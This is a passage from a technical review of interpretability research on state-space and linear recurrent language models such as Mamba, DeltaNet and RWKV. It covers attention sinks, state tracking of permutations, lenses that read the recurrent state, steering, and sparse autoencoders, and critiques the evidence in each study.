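where w₂₁ is its hidden-attention weight on the first token. A positive weight pulls x₂ towards x₁ and a negative one pushes it towards −x₁. The third token then reads two tokens that are moving into line, and so on. Nguyen and colleagues proved that for almost all starting points every token converges exponentially to x₁ or −x₁.

This analysis assumes an infinitely deep model and a symmetric matrix for comparing tokens. It also leaves out the convolution, the gate and the projections. A more general version lets the weights change with depth, provided they converge quickly.

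Like the over-smoothing analysis, the theory explains why token vectors might become alike, but it does not explain the sink in Falcon-Mamba. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the weight of an earlier token is a match between two vectors, multiplied by the earlier token's step size and by the decay since then. Once all tokens have converged to x₁, the matches and step sizes are equal and only the decay differs, so the most recent tokens should have the largest weights. For the first token to dominate, it would have to differ from the others in some way, such as having a much larger step size. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measurement as confirmation of their theory, but it concerns the first token's weight, while the theory concerns the convergence of token vectors.

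### More than one set of heads

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* defines a state sink as an unusually large step size at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the special marker that opens a text. This differs somewhat from a first-token sink. A large step size at the opening marker writes it strongly into an empty state, but a large step size at a later newline also erases part of what the marker left there.

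The researchers selected heads whose activation before the step-size function was clearly higher at the opening marker than at ordinary tokens, but was not clearly higher at other boundary tokens. They call this a probe, although it is a threshold on average activations and not a trained classifier. It selected 254 heads in Mamba-2 2.7B, about 5% of the total.

They then ablated these heads in a needle test with 1,024 tokens. The intact model succeeded in all 30 trials and the ablated model in none. Ablating the same number of random heads did no harm, and neither did ablating other heads with similarly large activations. The selected heads are necessary for the task, but this doesn't show that their function is retrieval. Ablating them also made newlines far harder to predict, so the model may have been too damaged to do the task.

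The paper's current version, which has a new title, concludes that these heads are one circuit but not the only one. The researchers chose the second of the two nearly separate sets described earlier by taking the heads with the highest activations. The table shows how much the loss rose when they ablated each set, compared with ablating random heads. The last two columns exclude the shared heads (13 in the larger model and 11 in the smaller one).

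| Model and tokens predicted | First selection | Second selection | First without shared heads | Second without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, at least one of the last two columns is clearly positive, so more than one set of heads matters. Both columns would be close to zero if the shared heads accounted for the whole effect. In the 1.3B model, the value for the first selection without its 11 shared heads is negative, which means the remaining heads mattered less than random heads. Most of the heads in that selection were therefore irrelevant to the effect.

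The heads' importance also doesn't come from the large step sizes used to identify them. Removing the token-dependent part of their step sizes, or replacing it with a typical value, changed the loss by at most 0.16, while removing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. This doesn't contradict Yarden and colleagues, who changed the step sizes of all heads at the ten digits the model had to remember. Step sizes can determine whether a model stores a particular number even if they don't reliably indicate which heads it depends on.

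Which units count as sinks depends on the measure. The researchers compared their selection with four other measures, one based on LongMamba's analysis of decay. They expected the top-ranked units to overlap by more than 40%, but found an overlap of 7% to 15%, compared with about 5% by chance.

A high activation is therefore a reason to test a head in Mamba-2, but not enough to show that a computation happens there. The paper suggests that this is because all channels in a Mamba-2 head share one step size, so a head can't specialise in one kind of boundary token as a Mamba-1 channel can. It calls for re-examining earlier work on models with shared step sizes and gives Sharma and colleagues' study of factual recall as an example, but that study used Mamba-1 and relied on interventions, not activation levels. The paper's own needle test is a better reason for caution with Mamba-1, because two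 different sets of channels each proved necessary, which means that separate step sizes don't guarantee a unique location either.

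## Tracking entities and world state

A recurrent model can keep a fact for thousands of tokens and still fail when later tokens change that fact. If Anna gives Ben a key and Ben then gives it to Clara, the model has to combine both events to work out who has the key. Researchers call this state tracking. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and similar SSMs have much the same limits as transformers, even though updating a state at every token would seem to suit them to this task.

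### Three cups and five cups

Suppose a ball lies under the first of three cups. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third puts the ball in third place. The same two swaps in the opposite order put it in second place. A model that tracks the ball must therefore account for the order of the swaps. The rearrangements of three cups form a group called S3, which has six elements. For five cups, the group is S5, which has 120.

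A Mamba layer has a diagonal transition, meaning it multiplies each state number by its own decay factor without mixing the numbers. Multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse order, so the product of the decays can't show which swap came first. Additional layers can overcome this limit for S3, the group of permutations of three items. The problem reduces to tracking whether the number of swaps is odd and keeping a count that wraps around at three, and a fixed number of layers is enough for both.

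No such reduction is known for S5. Merrill and colleagues proved that if the transitions are diagonal, or the same for every token, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which constant-depth circuits can solve. S5 is outside this class unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NC¹, and few researchers believe the two are equal. If S5 is outside TC⁰, longer sequences of swaps require more layers. The same limit applies to evaluating code and to tracking chess pieces when the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

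The theorem concerns sequences of any length, so a model can still learn short ones. But in experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to compose permutations, while a simple one-layer nonlinear recurrent network did.

### Why a factor of −1 helps

Parity is an even simpler problem. A light switch starts in the off position, and the model has to determine whether it is on after a series of presses. One state number is enough if the layer can multiply it by −1 at each press and by 1 otherwise. If the number starts at 1, the sequence press, wait, press, press gives −1, −1, 1, −1, and a negative number means the light is on.

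Mamba can't do this because its factor, exp(Δₜ a), is always positive. Suppose every token is a press, so that a layer applies the same update each time, h → αh + 1, starting from 0:

| α | State after 1, 2, 3 and 4 presses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

With α = 0.5, the state approaches 2 and soon hardly changes. With α = 1, it counts the presses, and later layers have to distinguish odd from even in ever larger numbers. With α = −0.5, it alternates at first but settles near 0.67. Only α = −1 keeps odd and even apart indefinitely. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved more generally that linear recurrent models with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special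 directions; for a diagonal transition matrix, the eigenvalues are the decay factors. Extending the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1] let both Mamba and DeltaNet solve parity.

In DeltaNet, the larger range also makes swaps possible. DeltaNet multiplies its old state by I − βkkᵀ, which scales the part along the key k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Let the state (1, 0, 0) mean that the ball is under the first cup, and suppose the layer uses the key (1, −1, 0)/√2 and writes nothing new. With β = 1, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), which no longer shows which of the first two cups hides the ball. With β = 2, it becomes (0, 1, 0), so the ball is now under the second cup. A ball under the third cup would stay there in both cases.

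A DeltaNet step with β = 2 is a reflection, which can swap two items. Rearranging five cups can take up to four swaps, but DeltaNet applies only one reflection per token. DeltaProduct, a 2025 extension, applies several. Mishra and colleagues explain that a layer can solve Sₖ, the task of tracking permutations of k items, by applying k − 1 reflections per token.

### Which models have these features

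The original Mamba and Mamba-2 have diagonal transitions with only positive factors. Gated DeltaNet normally has positive eigenvalues too, but its kkᵀ term mixes the numbers in the state, so Merrill and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless list it beside Mamba-2 as a model with diagonal or input-independent transitions. The range of β limits Gated DeltaNet in its usual form, and developers can change that range without redesigning the layer.

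Mamba-3 has complex-valued updates, so it can rotate a state value by 180 degrees, which multiplies it by −1. This solves parity. But complex numbers have the same product in any order, so the rotations alone can't represent the order of swaps.

RWKV-7 can have negative eigenvalues because it subtracts an erasing term from its decay, and *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the models with the extended range. However, Peng and colleagues chose a minimum decay of 0.545 for stability, so if the erasing strengths stay between 0 and 1, no eigenvalue can fall below 0.545 − 1 = −0.455. Ten sign flips at that factor would leave about 0.04% of the stored value. A given released model may therefore be able to do less than the general update rule permits, and it would be worth measuring the eigenvalues of trained RWKV-7 models.

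Mishra and colleagues instead put a nonlinearity inside the recurrence in M²RNN. The model tracked S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those in training, but the nonlinearity prevents it from processing all the tokens of a sequence in parallel during training.

### One head that tracks variables

An architecture that can track state may not learn to do so from next-token prediction. Siems and colleagues tested this with Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of their values. They trained models with 280 million parameters on 15,000 sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned to track the variables with all five random seeds and kept working on longer sessions. DeltaNet with β up to 1 and a transformer did not learn the task reliably.

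They then looked for the heads responsible. According to the theory, a head that performs swaps should set β near 2 and use keys from a small subspace. In layer 12, head 3 had a β near 2 for most tokens, and its keys lay in far fewer dimensions than those of any other head in the network. A small subspace is expected because the keys for all ten possible swaps of five variables span only four dimensions.

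To test the head's role, Siems and colleagues gradually reduced β in each head of layer 12 until it could no longer exceed 1. Only the change to head 3 lowered accuracy. They conclude that this head alone enables the model to track state, but they tested only one layer, and many β values elsewhere in the network also exceeded 1. Reducing β also weakens what the head writes, so the loss of negative eigenvalues may not explain the entire drop in accuracy. A more direct test would be to swap the head's recurrent state between two sessions. If the state holds the arrangement, the next printed value should match the swapped-in state.

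### When the text leaves the update uncertain

In these sessions, the model's input includes every shuffle. Real code is often less explicit. If a line swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, the model has to track probabilities.

Siems and colleagues show why this is hard for a linear recurrence. Suppose three positions contain elements 1, 2 and 3, and the state stores the probability of each element being in each position. After a random swap of positions 2 and 3, elements 2 and 3 each have a probability of 0.5 of being in either position. A print statement then reveals that position 2 contains element 2. The layer can set that entry to 1 and the entries this rules out to 0, but the entry for element 3 in position 3 stays at 0.5, when it should be 1 because no other position is left. Correcting it requires dividing by the total remaining probability, which a linear update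 can't do.

If the same two lines repeat, the entry falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and after 20 repetitions it is below a millionth. The output stage can rescale the numbers when it reads them, but only until they become too small for the computer's number format. Frequent print statements that cover all the variables prevent the decay. Siems and colleagues found a worse problem in a state that stores a probability for each complete arrangement, because a partial print can't restore the lost total. These worked examples cover two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but they don't show that a trained model uses either one or that no better representation exists.

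### How transformers track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5 and found two mechanisms for tracking state.

The first algorithm resembles an associative scan. The first layer combines each permutation with its neighbour, the second combines the resulting pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven doublings are enough for 100 permutations. Li and colleagues tested for this pattern with activation patching. They changed the first permutation, then restored the original activations for a growing part of the sequence. The stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected for an associative scan. Probes for the current arrangement also improved roughly exponentially with depth.

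The second mechanism first computes the parity of the result. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of the result depends only on the number of odd permutations in the sequence. Some early attention heads attend to the odd permutations, and the resulting parity rules out half the possible answers. A scan then finds the answer among those that remain. Models with this mechanism still got the parity right at sequence lengths where they no longer got the whole arrangement right.

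The mechanism a model learned depended on chance and on its earlier training. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the shortcut. The plain scan generalised better, but with both mechanisms, accuracy fell steeply at some point beyond the training length. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any of the transformers updated the arrangement step by step. Head 3 in DeltaNet does appear to update it this way, which would explain why longer sessions did not require more layers.

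### What the residual stream shows

Mamba can still learn parity on short sequences. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained four-layer models, including Mamba and a transformer, to track parity, S3 and bracket nesting depth on sequences of 40 tokens, and probed the residual stream after every layer. For parity and S3, the correct state was hard to read in Mamba's early layers but almost perfectly readable after the last one, while in the transformer it became readable more gradually. Bracket depth was already readable after the transformer's first layer, but became readable in Mamba only over several layers.

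Removing the short convolution lowered Mamba's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on S3 and 6.8 on parity, but had no significant effect on bracket depth. The convolution may help by combining neighbouring permutations before the SSM receives them, much like the first step of a scan. Bracket depth needs only a running count, so combining neighbours offers little benefit.

Jiang mainly asks whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. A common test removes the direction that the probe found and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Jiang fitted new probes after the removal, and in Mamba's last layer on the parity task, probe accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%. The information was still there in other directions, so Jiang removed one direction after another until new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The table shows how much of its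 above-chance accuracy the model lost when this was done at the last layer.

| Model and task | Directions removed, average | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, parity | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Transformer, parity | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Mamba, S3 | 97 | 97% | 1.0% |
| Mamba-2, S3 | 77 | 98% | 2.1% |
| Transformer, S3 | 96 | 97% | 3.9% |

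These results show that the single-direction test was misleading, but they reveal less about how Mamba tracks state, because in these tasks the state is also the answer the model has to give at each token. Only the output stage follows the last layer, so the answer has to be readable at that point, and removing it should do harm. Mamba's results on parity are surprising because the harm varied greatly between seeds. One model was unharmed by the removal of 23 directions, even though a new probe then scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some information must have survived in a form that the output stage could use but the probe could not.

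Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba-130M on bracket depth, and this model gives more informative evidence because the effect appears before the last layer. A probe was most accurate (99.0%) after layer 23, the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The same intervention had the largest effect at layer 19, where it lowered accuracy by 46 points, although this figure varied by about 20 points between seeds. The layer where a probe reads a variable best is therefore a poor guide to where the model is most sensitive to changes in it.

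All these probes read the residual stream, which receives from the recurrent state only what the current token's read vector extracts. A layer could store the position of every cup and output only the one relevant to the current token. A failed probe on the residual stream therefore doesn't show that the state lacks the information, and a successful probe doesn't show which layer's state held it.

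### Othello and chess

Board games test state tracking with more realistic sequences, because a model that sees only a list of moves has to work out the position. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work well by layer 4 if they predict whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Editing the model's activations along the directions these probes found changed which moves it predicted as legal, so the model uses this representation of the board to predict moves.

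The evidence for Mamba comes mostly from hobby projects. Othello-Mamba, by the developer alexandretl, reportedly reached a higher board accuracy than OthelloGPT, though its accuracy fell as the game went on. In *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, HaileyStormC compared a Mamba and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters and trained on the same games. Against a weak chess engine, Mamba won 74.9% of games and the transformer won 71.2%. When the games began with 20 random moves, the win rates fell to 45.6% and 42.4%. The similar drops suggest that neither model relied only on familiar openings.

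HaileyStormC also trained linear probes on 14,000 games. The probes predicted the material balance (the difference in total value between the two sides' pieces) accurately in most of Mamba's layers, and the engine's evaluation of the position somewhat less well. Accuracy was already high in the first layer for part of the game, and it dipped in a few scattered layers but not in the layers around them. HaileyStormC takes this as evidence that Mamba tracks the pieces and can build a representation of them within one layer.

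But the material balance is weak evidence that the model represents a complete board. Chess notation marks captures, so a model could estimate the balance by counting each side's captures without tracking where any piece stands. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used a much stricter test on a transformer, with a separate probe for each of the 64 squares and 13 possible contents per square. The standard notation in the Mamba games also gives the type of piece moved, which may make tracking easier than in the version of the task that Merrill and colleagues proved hard.

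In the only intervention, HaileyStormC averaged Mamba's activations separately for won and lost games and added the difference while the model played, with mixed results. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the activations affect how well the model plays, since the method doesn't change the represented position of any particular piece. A test like the OthelloGPT experiment would move one piece in Mamba's representation of the board and check whether the moves it predicts as legal change accordingly.

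### Entities in ordinary text

There is little evidence about state tracking in natural text. The names that layer 39 of Mamba-370M stores for indirect object identification never change, so that circuit doesn't involve state tracking. Jiang's closest test used a count of open brackets in real Python functions, and the results showed the same contrast between Mamba and transformers as those with artificial brackets. But the count included brackets inside comments and quoted text, and only 7 of the 16 possible depths occurred. Siems and colleagues note that architectures with better state tracking have so far brought only modest gains on real tasks.

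*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies transformers, but its design is useful here. The models read about objects that move between boxes. The paper uses one probe to decode the contents of all the boxes from a single token, and another to decode only the contents of the box that the text is currently describing. If only the second probe works, the model doesn't keep a complete, up-to-date record of the boxes in the residual stream.

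A purely recurrent model has to answer a question at the end of the text almost entirely from its recurrent states, but these need not record what each box currently contains. After the model reads "The apple is in box A. Move the apple to box B", the states could hold both statements, and later layers could pick the newer one when the question arrives.

There appears to be no published study that reads an entity's changing properties from the recurrent state of a pretrained Mamba, RWKV or hybrid model and then edits them there. Lenses fitted to the recurrent state make reading them more practical. A test would also have to distinguish an updated location from a stored list of moves. One way is to take two stories in which an apple reaches the same box by different routes, swap their recurrent states, and ask the model where the apple was before. If the answer matches the story that the swapped-in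 state came from, the state holds the apple's history as well as its current location.

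## Reading and steering concepts held in the recurrent state

Most tools for reading or steering concepts in a language model work on the residual stream of a transformer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools (steering vectors, the tuned lens and truth probes) on Mamba and RWKV, and all three worked with little adaptation. They also steered the recurrent state, but left the task of reading predictions from it for later work.

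### Transformer tools on recurrent models

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Paulo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being changed, and paired each answer that showed a behaviour with one that didn't. They computed the vector as the difference between the average activations at the two answer letters. They tested seven behaviours on chat versions of Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-5 7B, and on two transformers of similar size.

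Steering worked best in the middle layers, and its effects were modest. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. It hardly affected sycophancy in either model.

A vector computed from the recurrent states also steered both recurrent models. Using both vectors together usually helped slightly more than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This is unsurprising, since a change to the residual stream also changes what later layers write to their states. Steering through the state has a practical advantage, because one addition just before the reply can be enough, whereas the residual vector has to be added at every token. In one selected example, Paulo and colleagues added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" just before the reply, and RWKV told a story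 about dogs in French.

The logit lens applies a model's output stage to the residual stream of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a linear map, trained separately for each layer, to bring the result closer to the final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's first layers, it mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix for its input and output vocabulary.

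For the truth probes, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its scores ranged from 0.98 for sentiment to about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring. The probes read only the residual stream, so they don't show whether the recurrent state held the right answers.

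### A Jacobian lens for the state

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent a word in the same directions as the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption in transformers with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's final vectors. Wang and Reid extended the method to Mamba's recurrent state.

For the residual vector h at one layer and token, the lens is the matrix

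J = average of ∂Z/∂h

where Z is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors at this token and all later ones. The average covers tokens from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. To read a new activation, one multiplies it by J and applies the model's output stage, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. No one has to label any concepts, and the ranking covers words the model may use later as well as the next one.

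For the state lens, the recurrent state takes the place of h. A change to the state after token t can affect the output through what the layer reads at t, or through the state it passes to the next token. The total effect gₜ therefore follows from a recurrence that runs backwards through the text:

gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁ Aₜ₊₁

Here rₜ is the effect through the current read and A is the decay. In the three-token example of hidden attention, the reads were 1, 1 and 2 and the later decays were 0.90 and 0.61. If the rest of the model passes the outputs on unchanged, g (calculated with unrounded decays) is 2 at the third token, 1 + 2 × 0.61 ≈ 2.21 at the second and 3.00 at the first. A lens that ignored the future would give the first state a weight of 1. Wang and Reid fitted both versions of the lens.

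Researchers can learn different things from the state and the residual stream, because each can contain information the other lacks. The state can hold a concept that the layer doesn't read out at the current token, and the residual stream can contain something the model has just computed but not stored in that layer's state. The lenses for the state and the residual stream both translate into the same final coordinates, so researchers can compare or add their readings.

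Wang and Reid illustrate this with a question about what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer at "its northern border" and came back at the final token. The answer, Canada, depends on Washington, not Seattle, so the lens may have shown an association rather than a reasoning step. A question about the emerald birthstone gave the opposite pattern. "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the recurrent state's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

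### Six kinds of intermediate concept

Wang and Reid ran a systematic test with six families of prompts with known intermediate concepts: multi-step questions, translation, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry, word association and misspelled words. They converted each concept's best rank across all layers to a score, which is 1 for rank 1, about 0.5 for rank 10 and about 0 for rank 100. The score measures how readable the concept is, not how often the model answers correctly.

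| Model | Families where the state lens beat the residual lens | Families where the sum of both beat the residual lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, several inputs and outputs per channel | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The first column slightly favors the state lenses, since it uses whichever one scored better on each family. The advantage mostly remained when Wang and Reid considered only the middle half of each model, so it isn't just due to having many layers to choose from.

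The scores for Mamba-2 show how large the differences are. The combined reading scales the two lens outputs to equal length before adding them.

| Family | Residual lens | Logit lens | State lens | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
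| Association | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The result for typos is the most convincing, because the state lens beats both readings of the residual stream by about 0.4. On order of operations, much of the gap between the state lens (0.795) and the residual lens (0.460) comes from the weakness of the residual lens, since the simpler logit lens reached 0.647. In Pythia, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six families, so it seems poorly suited to something about Mamba-2's residual stream.

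Scrambling the coordinates of the state before reading it lowered the state lens's score to 0.164 or less on every family, so the lens's success depends on what the state contains. The evidence is weakest for poetry, where the lens scored 0.101 on the real state and 0.049 on the scrambled one. Adding a scrambled state to the residual reading still beat the residual reading alone on four families, so a small gain from combining the two is weak evidence that the state's contents help. The evidence is stronger for multi-step questions, where scrambling the state lowered the combined score from 0.679 to 0.431.

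### Words from a list

Wang and Reid also tested how long words remain readable. They gave the models lists of 80 countries, first names, surnames and cities, and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens found an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in the hybrid Nemotron 3.5. The residual lens found 2.1 in Pythia.

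This doesn't show that Mamba remembers more than a transformer, because Pythia keeps the earlier words in its KV cache, which the residual lens doesn't read. The count also depends heavily on how many layers are examined. In Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid went from a few layers to 63. Mamba-3 and Nemotron had only 23 layers with a state lens, so their lower counts don't imply a worse memory. A useful control would be to count equally common names that were not on the list, because a lens biased towards common names would find some listed words by chance.

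### Naming a concept instead of using it

To test whether the concepts matter to the model, Wang and Reid replaced one with another. Suppose a model is about to name Canada as an example of a country, and a and b are the lens directions for Canada and Brazil, scaled to length 1. Their method, sign-guarded steering, changes the activation x to

x + |x·a|(b − a)

The absolute value matters because x·a can be negative. If x·a is −2, the formula without the absolute value would add −2(b − a) and push the model away from Brazil. An older method, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of a and b in the activation, so it also pushes the model away from Brazil if the activation already contains more of b than of a.

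Sign-guarded steering, editing only the state, put the new word among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. Exchange edits did so once, and edits in random directions of the same size as the guarded edits never did. The comparison shows that the state can control the model's predictions, but not that guarded edits are more efficient than exchange edits, since the two were not matched in size.

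Getting a model to use the new concept is harder. In the two-hop tests, the model has to work out an intermediate concept and then answer a question about it. For a question about a first name, an edit that replaces Einstein with Newton should change the answer from "Albert" to "Isaac". Wang and Reid made sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream of four recurrent or hybrid models, and all four answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". The table gives the results of sign-guarded steering for 90 such questions.

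| Model | Requested answer, state edited | Requested answer, both edited | Edited concept named, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

The unedited models gave the requested answer at most once, so only Mamba-3 shows a clear effect from editing the state alone. Mamba-1's state edits covered just 12 layers, which may have weakened them. Editing the residual stream as well removed the effect. In one question, where the edits replaced an elephant with a snake, editing only the state made Mamba-3 give the requested answer, "tongue", but editing both made it answer "snake".

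This may happen because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word. A strong push along them could send the word straight to the output before later layers use it to find an answer. Wang and Reid leave the cause open. Pythia, which isn't recurrent, also named the edited concept in 72 of 90 cases. Without any edit, the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, which limits how often any method could redirect them.

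In another test, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state across the middle half of its layers. The model still gave all 37 of the answers it had initially gotten right. So although the concepts were readable there, either the model didn't need them or it had the same information elsewhere.

### Replacing one write to the state

Lens directions come from the model's vocabulary, but the state may also contain features without a single-word name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether recurrent states show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to find such features, but *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains one on the recurrent state of the hybrid model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each of its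 features is an outer product of two vectors, the same form as the update that a Gated DeltaNet layer writes to its state at each token.

A feature can therefore replace one of the model's own writes. Young did this at 4,851 positions where a feature was active, and in 92.4% of cases it changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. The figure was 88.1% for Mamba-2 370M, with features adapted to its update rule, but only 48% for Qwen3.5-4B, which is about chance. Deletion is also a weak baseline, and a replacement often preserved only part of the write's effect. In layer 9 of the smaller Qwen, replacement changed the predictions by a median of 0.40, compared with 1.09 for deletion. Fewer than 1% of the features reappeared when Young trained the autoencoder with another random seed, so the features are not yet reliable units of the model's memory.

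Young also calculated which write should make a chosen token more likely and inserted it at three successive positions at three times the normal strength. Tokens initially ranked between 100 and 1,000 then appeared in every 20-token continuation, compared with a third before. Across all four kinds of target, the rate rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%. The method had no effect in Mamba-2, but Young edited just one head there. Wang and Reid succeeded with edits to 33 layers, so the failure doesn't mean that Mamba-2's state can't be controlled.

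### Comparing concepts in Mamba and a transformer

Sparse autoencoders can also show whether two models learn the same concepts, as in the earlier feature matching between Mamba and Pythia. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger comparison on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M halfway through each model. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they looked for the best match among 32,768 Pythia features, using the Jaccard similarity:

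J = tokens where both features are active / tokens where at least one is active

Nagaraj and colleagues classed 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned and took this as evidence that different architectures learn the same concepts. But the best matches scored only between 0.23 and 0.41, and even the highest-scoring pair was active together on 41% of the tokens where either was active. The researchers set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing the scores, and had no baseline for unrelated features.

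Such a baseline could change the conclusion. If two independent features are each active on a share p of all tokens, their expected similarity is p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 1% and 0.38 when p is 55%. Without the features' activity rates, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.38 reflects a strong match or chance.

Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the few features below the threshold. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to represent unrelated kinds of formatting with one feature. They acknowledge that the smaller Mamba dictionary could have the same effect, and this is a single pair of features from two very small models. The earlier comparison is better evidence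 of shared features because it used dictionaries of equal size and a second Pythia model as a baseline.

### A bottleneck near the end of the model

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) interpreted Mamba and then tried to improve it. They split the parameters of Mamba-130M into sparsely used parts and used entropy to measure how widely their influence was spread in each layer. The entropy peaked at layer 20 of 24. Their slides report a similar layer in five sizes of Mamba, between 83% and 90% of the way through the model.

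They attribute the bottleneck mainly to the layer's step-size bias, a learned constant that sets each channel's default step size before the current token adjusts it. In their account, the bias forces information through too few channels. To counteract this, they multiplied activations in the layer by a constant, without retraining the model. The conference abstract reports an average gain of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks; the full paper gives the same average for seven models. The abstract describes multiplying by a single scalar, but for Mamba-130M they used two, multiplying 435 of the layer's 768 dimensions by 5 and another 155 by 2.

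The gain alone doesn't confirm this account, because amplifying most of a late layer could help for many reasons. Some controls suggest that the choice of layer and dimensions matters. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, accuracy was 72.5% with the chosen edit, 59% to 69% with edits to nearby layers, and 67% with random dimensions in the same layer. But the unmodified model also scored 72.5%, so the chosen edit left accuracy unchanged in this comparison, although the paper elsewhere reports that IFEval improved more than any other benchmark.

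The ablation results are even harder to reconcile with this account. Removing layer 20 raised accuracy on ordinary text from 63.5% to 77.0%, and removing only its step-size-sensitive dimensions raised it to 78.0%. If useful information has to pass through these dimensions, removing them should lower accuracy. Sunku Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer concentrates information so badly that both amplifying and removing it can help. Because this explanation fits both results, neither gives it much support. The edit also leaves the step-size bias unchanged, so it can't show that the bias causes the problem. A more direct test would be to change only the bias and measure both how long the layer retains earlier tokens and how well the model performs.

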